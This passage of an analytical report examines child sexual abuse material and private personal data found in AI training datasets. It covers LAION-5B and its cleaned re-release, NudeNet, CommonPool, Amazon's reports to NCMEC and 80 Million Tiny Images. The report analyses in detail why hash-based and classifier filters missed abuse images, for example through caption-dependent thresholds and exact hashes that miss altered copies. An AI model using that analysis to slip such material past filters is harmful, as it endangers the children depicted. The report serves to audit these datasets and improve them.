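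Some uncertainty would remain even if someone could look at every picture. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION-5B contains many intimate pictures, such as nude selfies, that the people in them probably never meant to share, and that a viewer often cannot tell whether the person is of age. He treats these pictures as a separate problem. Some presumably show minors, but nobody can say how many without knowing who the person is and when the picture was taken.

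It is also hard to judge how much the focus on high unsafe scores distorted the result. LAION reports that most of the images Thiel's team detected scored above 0.95, and that Thiel sent LAION separate hashes for the 92 that scored lower. These figures don't show that low-scoring CSAM is rare, because the team began with the highest-scoring images and its neighbour searches then looked for pictures similar to the ones it found there. This method would find few low-scoring images even if there were many.

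The numbers don't cover other datasets. Jones (2023) notes in *A widely used AI image training database contained explicit pictures of children* that the team scanned only LAION's.

### Known images on ordinary websites

Much of what the team found was known CSAM that was still on the open web. Some of it was on mainstream social networks, blogging services and adult video sites, even though many large platforms check pictures against hash lists.

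Thiel told Hendrix about one reason that abuse material remains on platforms that scan uploads, which he had not thought much about before the audit. Platforms usually check a picture when somebody uploads it, so they miss pictures uploaded before the checks began and pictures whose hashes were added to the lists later. A crawl of the whole web collects pictures from a decade or more, including these. Giving the platforms the benefit of the doubt, Thiel assumed that this explained a reasonable share of the material on them, and he suggested that they scan their old content again. Dataset builders therefore can't assume that a picture is safe because it comes from a site that scans uploads.

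### Why LAION's filter missed the material

LAION had written a filter to catch this kind of image. When the press asked about the audit, LAION described its filters as "rigorous" and pointed to four steps in its August 2021 announcement. Jones asked how the images had got past them and received no answer, but the published description of the steps explains much of how they did.

LAION's filter had two stages, and LAION removed an image only if it failed both. The second stage checked for signs of a child, but only in images that the first had matched to a sexual category word.

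An abuse image whose two closest category words were "selfie" and "illustration" would therefore have stayed in the dataset, however clearly it showed a child. The first stage had caught only four of the twelve explicit images in LAION's own check. If it caught a third of all explicit images, the whole filter could have removed at most a third of the CSAM, or 30 per cent if the second stage caught 90 per cent of what reached it. Because the sample was so small, the first stage's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent. Schuhmann wrote in the announcement that explicit images were rare enough to make the tagging errors "not an issue". That may be a fair view of pornography in a research dataset, but a filter against CSAM has to catch images even when they are rare.

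The second stage also had weaknesses. Thiel told Hendrix that some of LAION's keywords made sense and others didn't. People who post abuse images rarely label them with the legal term for a minor, so searching captions for that term finds little. CLIP can't make up for this, because being under age is a legal status, which a model trained on pictures and captions doesn't represent well. The filter may also have missed material in other languages, since LAION wrote it in 2021 for an English dataset and well over a third of LAION-5B has non-English captions. The caption that led to the audit was in Spanish, and an English word list would miss it unless the software translated it first. Schuhmann and colleagues say only that they used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content, so it isn't clear how far LAION adapted the steps for the larger dataset.

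Thiel had no doubt that the filter discarded some abuse images, but nobody knows how many because LAION never had experts check the discarded images. The audit counted only the abuse images that the filter missed, so nobody can calculate the filter's failure rate.

By 2022, LAION had a newer classifier that recognised explicit images better than its category words did. It correctly classified most of the CSAM that Thiel found as explicit, with unsafe scores above 0.9. But LAION used the scores only to label images, not to remove them.

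LAION's largest omission was that it did not compare its images with hash lists. Thiel told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted a child-safety organisation, it could have removed "100% of all known samples" while it was building the dataset. This is slightly too optimistic, because a hash list from 2021 or 2022 lacks everything that analysts added later, and an exact hash misses altered copies. At its default speed, PhotoDNA's online service would also have taken more than 300 years to check the 50 billion images that LAION began with. But LAION's software already downloaded every image to compute its CLIP embedding. Hashing each image at that point and checking the hash against a list would have added very little work, and would have caught many of the images that the Stanford team later found by the same kind of lookup.

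### What LAION's team knew

Explaining the omission to Jones, Thiel said child safety "is not an issue people necessarily think about when starting their projects". His impression was that AI enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures had built the dataset.

The LAION team had considered the risk of illegal content. In 2021 a researcher asked on LAION's public Discord chat server how the team dealt with potentially illegal data. According to 404 Media, the lead engineer Richard Vencu answered that distributing a link to such an image could perhaps count as illegal. The team had tried to remove these links, he wrote, "but there's no guarantee all of them are out". Schuhmann also wrote in an announcement that year that the team could not guarantee that Common Crawl was free of potentially illegal content and felt obliged to do its best to filter it out.

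LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told Bloomberg in 2023, before the audit appeared, that he was unaware of any CSAM in LAION-5B. According to The Register's account of the interview, he also admitted that he "did not review the data in great depth". This is consistent with what Vencu wrote two years earlier. The team knew that its filter might miss some material and had no way to tell whether it did.

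Google had also publicly warned about LAION's data, though not about CSAM. It trained its first Imagen image generator partly on LAION-400M. The developers' audit of that dataset found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and Google decided not to release the model.

Two researchers who spoke to 404 Media suspect that dataset builders would rather not look for abuse material. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University said that companies "just don't want to know". Bryce Westlake, who teaches forensic science, thought that they avoid drawing attention to the problem because they have no solution to it. These explanations fit LAION less well than they fit companies that keep their data secret, because LAION published its list and its search tools, and Schuhmann and colleagues asked users to report harmful content that the filters had missed.

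It was slow to act on at least one such report, however. In August 2022, somebody told Hugging Face about a LAION-5B entry that seemed to describe "something related to pedophilia". One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was already dead, but that the team had removed the entry anyway because of its caption. Champandard, who noticed the exchange before or soon after he contacted Stanford, called the seven-month wait "highly questionable".

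## How LAION withdrew, cleaned and re-released its dataset

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report appeared. It said in a notice that it was "temporarily taking down" the datasets until it could be sure they were safe. It told 404 Media that this included LAION-400M as well as LAION-5B. The Hugging Face page for the multilingual part of LAION-5B showed only a message that LAION had asked for it to be disabled.

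After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION wrote in its notice that anyone holding CSAM data must delete it immediately under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. LAION also deleted its own copies wherever it suspected they contained links to CSAM, and urged everyone who used LAION-5B to delete the dataset or remove the suspect links. Removing the links was hardly practical, because almost nobody outside the child-protection organisations and the Stanford team knew which ones were suspect. The dataset stayed offline for eight months, until LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

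### Who should have heard first

When LAION announced the new version, it complained that it had learned of the problem from Bloomberg, one day before the report's release, and not from Stanford. Computer security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the affected organisation and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. LAION argued that Stanford should have done the same, since it had known about the links for weeks or even months.

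This complaint has some merit. The audit began in September, so anyone who downloaded LAION-5B that November received links that the Stanford team may already have identified. LAION withdrew everything within about a day of hearing the news, and would presumably have acted as quickly if it had been told a month earlier.

Neither Thiel nor the Stanford Internet Observatory appears to have answered the complaint publicly, but some of their statements about the audit are relevant to it. The person who brought Thiel the original tip had already tried and failed to get someone to act. The observatory also reported the image links to NCMEC and C3P so that the pictures could be removed at their source, which mattered more for the children in them than a change to LAION's list.

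The comparison with computer security is also imperfect. Keeping a software flaw secret protects customers until the company can send them a patch. LAION had no way to patch the copies that people had already downloaded, and those people needed to know about the problem.

None of this explains why reporters heard about the study before LAION did. 404 Media also had it ahead of publication. The team could have told LAION when it briefed the press, or a week before, with very little harm to the audit. The two sides cooperated afterwards, and Thiel gave LAION information about his findings in February 2024 and a long list of hashes in April.

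### Why LAION couldn't just delete the links

Thiel told Hendrix that he had begun the project hoping to find the abuse images, get them out of the datasets and be done. But Hugging Face keeps datasets in Git, which records every change to a file. If LAION had deleted a few thousand rows, the public change log would have listed exactly those rows, giving every reader a directory of abuse material. Thiel wasn't sure whether publishing such a log would be legal.

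Hiding the log would not have solved this, because thousands of people might have kept the old list, and any of them could have compared it with the new one to see what was missing. Thiel therefore thought the dataset needed a much bigger change, such as removing all explicit material, all images of children or all images whose artists had opted out. In his report, as quoted by Fortune, he advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material".

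LAION also chose to remove many more links than the suspect ones, so that comparing the two versions yields a huge list that doesn't show which links are suspect. By LAION's figures, it removed 65 million entries, of which 2,236 had matched a list of known or suspected abuse material. That is about 29,000 other entries for every match.

The same comparison lets people clean an old copy by deleting every entry that is absent from the new version. This removes the suspect entries without anyone having to know which they were. LAION calls this safe, and for a research group with a copy on its servers, it is much safer than handling a list of abuse links. But the abuse links are hidden only because the other deleted entries outnumber them, so the method works best if the images they point to are also offline.

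### Matching 5.85 billion entries against the lists

LAION did not open any of the suspect links. It compared the exact image hashes it had computed in early 2023 with hashes from IWF, C3P and Thiel. It also compared hashes of the links, which can identify a known address even if the file behind it has changed. Only one entry matched this way.

| Date in 2024 | Source of the list | Hashes on the list | Entries matched |
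|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | IWF | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 20 March | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| 26 March | IWF, wider selection | 2.2 million | 18, including the first 11 |
| 24 April | Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The C3P list and the larger IWF list together make up the 16.2 million hashes that LAION cites. LAION's announcement gives the results as 1,129 + 18 + 1,714 = 2,236, but the three numbers add up to 2,861. The difference of 625 comes from entries that matched more than one list.

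LAION was already working with IWF when it withdrew the dataset, but IWF's list alone would have matched only 18 entries, less than 1 per cent of the eventual total. C3P's list was about six times as long and matched about sixty times as many entries. LAION doesn't explain why. Finding almost no matches against one organisation's list is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

Thiel's short list contributed even more. C3P and IWF together can account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 entries, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's hashes. Nearly half of the suspect entries were missing from the 16.2 million hashes supplied by two of the world's main child-protection organisations. The most likely explanation is that those hashes match only identical files, while Thiel had also used PhotoDNA and Thorn's classifier. Once he had found an entry with either tool, LAION could find it again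 using an exact hash.

### The two new versions

LAION released Re-LAION-5B in two versions. Both leave out the 2,236 matched entries, along with links to private pictures of children that Human Rights Watch had reported. They differ in how much else LAION removed.

For the version called "research", LAION removed entries that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. It chose those words on the advice of child-protection organisations. LAION reports that this filter removed 1.121 per cent of the original dataset. For "research-safe", it removed every entry with an unsafe score above 0.45, whatever the caption, to get rid of most pornography. It reports that this step removed 3.044 per cent, or 176 million entries.

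LAION says it chose the 0.95 threshold because most of the matches scored above 0.99 and the lowest scored 0.95. But in its own log of the work, LAION mentions 92 of Thiel's samples that scored below 0.95. LAION could remove those using their hashes, but the threshold exists to catch abuse images that nobody has catalogued, and some of those presumably score below 0.95 too.

A larger weakness is that the research version, like LAION's 2021 filter, removes an uncatalogued image only if both its score and the words in its caption are suspicious, so an explicit abuse image with a harmless caption stays in. The research-safe version would remove that image on its score alone, a rule LAION also uses for all the smaller datasets it now derives from LAION-5B. The research-safe version is the better choice for anyone who doesn't need explicit material.

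Users must give their affiliation or contact details and accept conditions before downloading either version. LAION strongly advises against using the datasets in industry, but it released them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

### A quarter of a billion entries unaccounted for

LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 323 million fewer than the 5.85 billion Schuhmann and colleagues reported for the original. The stated removals for the research version account for 65 million of the missing entries, but not for the other 258 million or so, which made up 4.4 per cent of the original dataset.

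The published total must be for the research version. The three files LAION lists for that version on Hugging Face together hold about that many rows, while the files it lists for research-safe hold noticeably fewer.

| Pairs, in billions | LAION-5B | Research | Research-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.10 |
| Other languages | 2.26 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| Language not identified | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
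| Total | 5.85 | 5.53 | 5.35 |

The two new versions differ by about 177 million pairs, which nearly matches the 176 million that LAION reports for the stricter filter. So the stricter filter probably removed its 3.044 per cent in addition to the earlier removals, although LAION describes that figure as a share of the original. The unexplained loss must have happened before the two versions split. It also varied by language. The research version has about 7 per cent fewer English pairs than the original, but only 3 per cent fewer pairs with no identified language.

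LAION gives no reason for the loss, but its announcement says that Re-LAION-5B contains only links that it has checked against the lists. LAION could check an entry only if it had a hash for the image, and it could not have hashed an image that was already offline in early 2023. It may therefore have dropped all such entries. However, LAION also writes that it computed hashes for "all" the original images, so this explanation remains a guess.

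If the guess is right, these deletions improved safety, because nobody could have checked the deleted entries against any list of image hashes. The deletions also make comparing the old and new versions less revealing than LAION claims, because each matched link is now hidden among about 145,000 others.

### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM and says the figure "clearly refutes" claims that LAION-5B contained many thousands of such links.

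LAION has a good argument that 2,236 is an upper limit on the number of matched links that still worked. A match shows only that the image was on a list, not that the link still worked. Child-protection organisations try to get catalogued images taken down, so many of the matched links were probably dead by 2024. LAION goes further and estimates that about 1,228 were dead, by subtracting the 1,008 that Stanford had validated as live. This assumes that the Stanford team had found every live link, although it examined only about half a per cent of the dataset.

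Most people were asking how much abuse material LAION-5B had contained when developers trained models on it, and dead links matter less for that question. The figure of 2,236 can't be an upper bound on that amount, because the lists lack uncatalogued images. LAION sometimes allows for this by limiting its claim to material "known by our partner organizations", but its conclusion about "many thousands" omits the limit. Exact hashes also miss altered copies of catalogued images, and the 1,089 entries that matched only Thiel's list suggest that this was common.

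A method that biologists use to count fish gives a rough idea of how many entries both searches missed. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake must hold many more fish than either catch. Here the first catch is the roughly 1,140 entries that matched C3P's or IWF's hashes, and the second is the 1,714 that matched Thiel's. About 620 are in both. If the two searches were independent, the total would be

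1,140 × 1,714 / 620 ≈ 3,150

The searches were not independent. C3P had checked many of Thiel's finds and may have added some to its own list, which would make the estimate too low. Exact and perceptual matching also tend to find different copies, which would make it too high. The estimate is only a rough guess, and it leaves out any material that neither method could find. But the two searches cannot establish a maximum, because each missed so much of what the other found.

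Thiel's total is also higher than LAION's supposed upper bound. He reported 3,226 suspected entries, a figure LAION did not mention in its announcement. The 3,114 hashes he sent to LAION presumably came from those entries, and at least 1,400 of them matched none of LAION's hashes. Perhaps some websites had served a slightly different file when LAION computed its hashes, or perhaps LAION had no hash for those images. Some of the unmatched entries may not have been abuse material, since nobody had confirmed that they were, but LAION's failure to match them does not show that they were harmless.

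LAION's search is best read as a second minimum count, one that used different lists and covered the whole dataset. It found more than twice as many entries as outside organisations had validated in 2023. That is at the low end of Thiel's guess, if he meant a multiple of the validated entries.

### What happened to the old copies

LAION strongly urged research groups to switch to Re-LAION-5B, but it cannot make them do so. In *Questions, answered*, a page about its datasets, LAION says it can remove personal data only from copies it controls, not from others, such as old releases circulating by torrent. Torrent users share files directly between their own computers, so there is no central copy to take down.

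Hosting companies can block access to copies that other people upload. Hugging Face replaced one such copy with a notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which mentions the old version's legal issues and links to the new one. The number of copies remaining on university and company servers is unknown.

The replacement has also made it harder to tell which models were trained on the original data. On Hugging Face, the address of the original English dataset now leads to the research-safe version, and LAION's page for that version lists 33 models as trained or fine-tuned on it. Some of them date from October 2023, before the cleaned dataset existed, so they must have been trained on the original.

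### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. When Thiel spoke to Hendrix at the end of December 2023, he knew of no platform that had removed such a model, although he thought most of the harm came from the models, not the dataset. His main concern was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early and lightly filtered version of the image generator. His report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on it that lacked added safety measures.

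Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from the company Runway, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. People were still downloading it eight months after the audit. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cites a count of more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in a single month, which made it the site's most popular image generator. When asked why Hugging Face still hosted it, a spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer variant.

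The model disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed it and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Runway didn't mention child safety. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. The timing suggests that such questions played a part, but Runway has not confirmed this.

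The withdrawal had little practical effect. The model and hundreds of others derived from it were still available on another large model-sharing site. That site told IEEE Spectrum that it didn't know what data the model had been trained on and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. By 7 September, someone else had put a copy back on Hugging Face, which showed about 2.4 million downloads for that copy in late 2025.

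Thiel told reporters that LAION had made significant improvements and that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The original publisher of a downloadable model or dataset can stop offering it but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### LAION's next big dataset

In 2024, LAION concluded from its search that current filters were not reliable enough to keep CSAM out of a web-scale dataset. It recommended that anyone building such a dataset get hash lists from organisations such as IWF and C3P, and proposed a shared initiative to make these lists available to researchers.

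LAION's largest release since then was LAION-BVD, published with several research institutes in August 2026. It contains 1.3 billion links, taken from Common Crawl, to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. The team downloaded 80 million of the videos, about 1,500 years of footage. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) write in *LAION-BVD* that they applied no additional safety filters when collecting the data because "these platforms are moderated for harmful and unsafe content". The later processing steps they describe remove material such as very short videos, motionless clips and black frames.

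LAION-BVD is likely to contain less abuse material than a crawl of the whole web, because it draws on three moderated platforms and videos they have already deleted can't be downloaded. About 40 per cent of the team's download attempts failed, some perhaps because the platform had deleted the video. Image hashes can't be compared directly with video files, so LAION could not have reused its 2024 method unchanged.

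The Stanford audit found known abuse images even on large platforms that scan uploads, so a host's moderation is a weak reason for dataset builders to skip their own check. No evidence suggests that LAION-BVD contains CSAM, but according to the published account, the team did not check for it.

A mistake would also have worse consequences. In 2024, LAION could say that it had "never distributed image content itself", but Hochlehnert and colleagues offer the raw LAION-BVD videos to research institutions that accept the terms of use. If the dataset contained an abuse video, those institutions would receive the file itself, even if the platform had since deleted the original.

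## Abuse material and private images in other training datasets

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures, went online in June 2019, three years before LAION-5B. Researchers use it to train nudity detectors, which can keep explicit pictures off websites and out of other datasets. According to Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025), C3P announced on 22 October 2025 that NudeNet contained images of child abuse.

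### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) combined image-matching software with manual review, which most other auditors cannot lawfully do. According to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the search found nearly 680 images that C3P knows or suspects to be CSAM or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims. Unpublished reported more than 120 victims, but C3P counted images, and one child can appear in several.

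The 680 images C3P found are about one in 1,000 pictures in the dataset, compared with one in 1.8 million for the suspected entries in LAION-5B. We should expect a much higher share in a collection of nudity, and C3P's total also includes harmful pictures that may not count as CSAM. But C3P only looked for abuse images it already knew, so 680 is a minimum.

The builders of NudeNet had less excuse than LAION for missing these images. One person could have viewed every picture for a second each in about five working weeks. PhotoDNA's online service could have checked them all in less than two days at its default speed.

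C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. The 13 are more serious because NudeNet contains image files, not links, so anyone who downloaded the full dataset received the abuse images. If those 50 are representative, about 65 works in total used the dataset, but C3P doesn't say how it chose the 50.

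C3P sent a removal notice to the file-sharing site that had offered NudeNet since 2019, and the images C3P identified are no longer available there.

### Family photographs in LAION-5B

Legal photos can also harm the children in them. In June 2024, the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that it had found 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B. In July, it reported finding 190 photos of children from all of Australia's states and territories (*Australia*, 2024).

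The photos show births, birthday parties, school events and children in swimsuits. Some captions or links contain a child's name. In one Australian example, the caption gives the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch could not find this information anywhere else online. Families had posted some photos on personal blogs, and others came from schools or hired photographers. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted" so that it wouldn't appear in searches.

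Human Rights Watch says that it reviewed less than 0.0001 per cent of LAION-5B for each report, which is fewer than 5,850 entries. It found 190 photos of Australian children, a rate of over 3 per cent. At that rate, the whole dataset would contain about 190 million such photos, or seven for every person in Australia. The group must have searched where it expected to find these pictures, although it doesn't describe how. The reports are proof that the photos were in the dataset, but they can't be used to estimate how many more there are. The group itself says that its count is probably far too low.

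Human Rights Watch also reports that classmates used AI to make sexual deepfakes of at least 85 Brazilian girls. The classmates took the girls' photos from social media, not from LAION-5B. The suggested indirect link to the dataset is that training on photos of real children helps a model produce convincing pictures of other children.

LAION confirmed that the photos were in its dataset and promised to remove them. In its later account of the cleaning, it said it had received 399 links from Human Rights Watch in two batches and found private information in "only a part" of them, but removed every matching link. LAION doesn't say how large that part was or what it counted as private. It may have looked for names and addresses, while Human Rights Watch was concerned with any identifiable child.

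LAION also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for removing the photos from the internet, which it called the most effective protection. Deleting a photo at its source keeps it out of future crawls, but parents may not know that a school or photographer has posted it, and the owner of the unlisted video had already tried to limit who saw it.

### Identity documents and faces in CommonPool

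CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion captioned image links that the DataComp project released in April 2023. It is more than twice the size of LAION-5B, and the two overlap substantially because both come from Common Crawl. CommonPool's builders did more to protect privacy than LAION-5B's. They ran a face detector over the images, and their download tool blurs every detected face unless the user turns this off.

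Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tested how well this worked and searched for other personal information. In April 2025 they downloaded a version with 12.8 million randomly selected entries, 0.1 per cent of the full dataset. Because the selection was random, they could scale their counts up to the full dataset, which neither Human Rights Watch nor the Stanford team could do.

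The team used software to read any text in the images, then ran that text and the captions through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects names, card numbers and similar details. Presidio often flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged entries and counted only those they could confirm. They found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and American social security numbers.

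A keyword search for résumés returned 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still had a working image. The researchers removed illegible pages, templates and obvious fakes, which left 805. For 168 of these, they found a person online who matched the résumé in at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such résumés in all of CommonPool, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000.

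| | Found in the sample | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés of people with a confirmed online presence | 168 of 12.8 million entries | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces, none of which the detector found | 854 of 100,000 images | 100 to 119 million |
| Entries from sites in American children's privacy schemes | 315 of 12.8 million entries | 272,000 to 358,000 |

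The estimate for résumés is conservative, because many of the other 637 may also belong to real people who have no public profile. If all of them did, the total would be about 800,000. Some of the résumés include a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Others list contact details for referees, who may never have posted anything themselves.

To check for missed faces, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images from CommonPool. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and confirmed human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or false detections. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, too small to identify most people by the face alone, but some were large and clear. At least 48 of the 854 images showed a child unmistakably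 under 13. At a rate of 48 per 100,000 images, CommonPool would contain about 6 million unblurred pictures of young children.

Blurring a face also doesn't remove information stored elsewhere in the file. Cameras and phones can tag a photo with the place and time it was taken, and CommonPool's download tool copies these tags into the user's dataset. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The team examined 5,000 of those and found exact coordinates in 28.6 per cent, which suggests that the whole collection contains about 29 million such images. Around 6 per cent of the images with exact coordinates also included somebody's full name.

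The confidence intervals account only for sampling error. They don't account for personal information that the tools missed, or for the researchers' focus on English text. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the image links no longer worked, though the captions remain in the list. In about a fifth of those cases, the server refused access, so the owner may have decided to block automated downloads after CommonPool came out.

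CommonPool's builders had warned in their documentation that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They intended it for academic research, but the licence permits commercial use. Hugging Face, which hosts the list, also offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data. Few people would think to use it, because they would first have to suspect they were in the dataset. Hong and colleagues did not search for CSAM, so their audit doesn't show whether CommonPool has the same problem as LAION-5B.

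### Amazon's million reports

In 2024, NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI. In 2025, it received more than 1.5 million. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, an account Amazon uses to report what it finds when it scans data for its AI projects.

People outside Amazon at first misunderstood these reports. NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, and Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the New York Times treated the resulting total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and that a press release for a Senate bill repeated the idea.

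In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), explained Amazon's reports. Amazon had compared its training data with hashes of known CSAM and removed the matches before training. Bloomberg found that none of the reports concerned AI-generated images. A spokesperson said that 99.97 per cent of them came from scanning "non-proprietary training data" and that Amazon had set an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. The threshold suggests that Amazon was using perceptual hashes and accepting matches between pictures that were not very similar.

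Amazon then had people review the matches. In April 2026, in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) gave the results:

| Amazon's training-data scans in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM reported to NCMEC | 1,098,047 |
| Confirmed after human review | 4,376 |
| False positives, later retracted | 1,093,671 |

Only one report in 251 was correct. Amazon says in its transparency report that it scanned "billions" of items. If it scanned two billion, its software wrongly flagged only about one harmless item in 1,800. False reports still far outnumbered correct ones because abuse material was so rare in the data, which is known as the base-rate problem.

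The confirmed images would then make up about 2.2 per million items, or 0.4 per million if Amazon scanned ten billion items. LAION-5B's rate of suspected entries, about 0.55 per million, falls within that range, so Amazon's data may have contained abuse material at a similar rate. However, both counts are incomplete and came from different methods.

### Why investigators could not use the reports

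A social network that reports an abuse image can usually name the account that uploaded it, which gives the police a suspect. A scan of training data doesn't identify an uploader, so the most useful thing it can provide is the image's web address, which NCMEC can use to ask the host to delete the image. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, hosts removed images and videos an average of 2.6 days after such notices.

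Amazon's reports gave almost no information about where the images came from. Pfefferkorn's contact at NCMEC told her that the reports didn't include the file or its hash either, so NCMEC couldn't check them. NCMEC learned about the false positives only about a week before Bloomberg published its story. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that the reports were "inactionable".

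Amazon said in January that it lacked the necessary data "because of how this data is sourced". In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. NCMEC's account, as summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, suggests that Amazon had chosen this arrangement. According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company had intentionally designed its systems not to collect or keep information about the content or the associated user.

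By April, Amazon was able to give NCMEC web addresses for confirmed images "where available", so it could trace at least some of them after all. If it had done so at the time, hosts could have deleted those images up to a year earlier.

In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that Amazon now has people check its matches before reporting them and includes the source addresses and files in its reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The published review covers only 2025. Amazon AI Services also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, but the letter to Grassley doesn't give the number that were correct.

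### Open and closed datasets

Other companies search their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found potential CSAM and reported it to NCMEC. Meta said that it scans its data but would not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said that it scans its training data and has not reported any such material from it. The statements, as Bloomberg reported them, don't include how many items each company scanned or how, so a company that reports nothing may have cleaner data or a weaker search.

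NCMEC's figures are hard to reconcile. In January, McNulty said that companies other than Amazon had sent only "a handful of reports" from their AI work. But NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published in March, lists more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data besides Amazon's. McNulty may have considered 12,000 few next to a million, or NCMEC may have classified more reports after the interview. If most of those 12,000 reports are correct, other companies together found more abuse material than the 4,376 images Amazon confirmed.

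Outsiders can learn much more about an open dataset than a closed one. C3P could examine the pictures in NudeNet, and Hong and colleagues could measure how often CommonPool's face detector failed. A parent who finds a child's photo in LAION-5B can point to the exact entry. Nobody outside Amazon has its data, so outsiders can do none of this, and only Amazon could correct its first count.

LAION argues that openness is also the safest approach, since anyone can inspect an open dataset and help improve it. This is true only if someone with the right tools looks. NudeNet was available for more than six years before C3P announced its findings, and during that time its distributor supplied researchers with abuse images. A company that keeps its data private doesn't spread the images this way, and it can check every file before training, including those whose links later die.

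Private scanning protects the public only as far as the company does it well, and outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of that. Thiel told Bloomberg that companies should be more open about how they gather and analyse their data, and that for them collecting it quickly is "a much higher priority than doing safety analyses". A class action in August 2026 accused Elon Musk's company xAI of training its Grok model on real CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images* (2026), and outsiders cannot settle that dispute by searching a public list. NCMEC's published breakdown also does not name the companies behind the 12,000 other reports.

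## Hate speech and pornography in image-text datasets

Unlike auditors who look for CSAM, those who look for pornography or hate speech can usually open the pictures, read the captions and publish examples for others to check, but they have difficulty deciding which content is pornographic or hateful.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The problem was easy to see in 80 Million Tiny Images, an early dataset that used slurs as labels. Researchers at MIT and New York University built it in the late 2000s to train software that recognises objects. It held 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words compiled at Princeton, entered them into image search engines, and labelled each picture with the noun used to find it. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* puts the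 number of nouns at more than 53,000. WordNet includes racist and sexist insults, and nobody removed them.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, counted the pictures under some of the offensive labels in the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the same racist slur, and other labels called people sex offenders. More than 1,700 publications had cited the dataset by then, but Prabhu and Birhane write that nobody had audited it.

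They also found sexual pictures taken without consent in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that helped start the current era of AI. With a reverse image search, they could easily identify people in some of these pictures, mostly women, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They told the curators but did not publish how many such pictures there were or where they were, because publicity might have led more people to the pictures.

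The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020) reports that MIT removed Tiny Images after The Register asked about the audit. The builders apologised, asked everyone to delete their copies and said the dataset would never return. They said the collection was too large to check by hand and the pictures too small for people to recognise reliably. They wrote that manual inspection "will not guarantee that offensive images can be completely removed".

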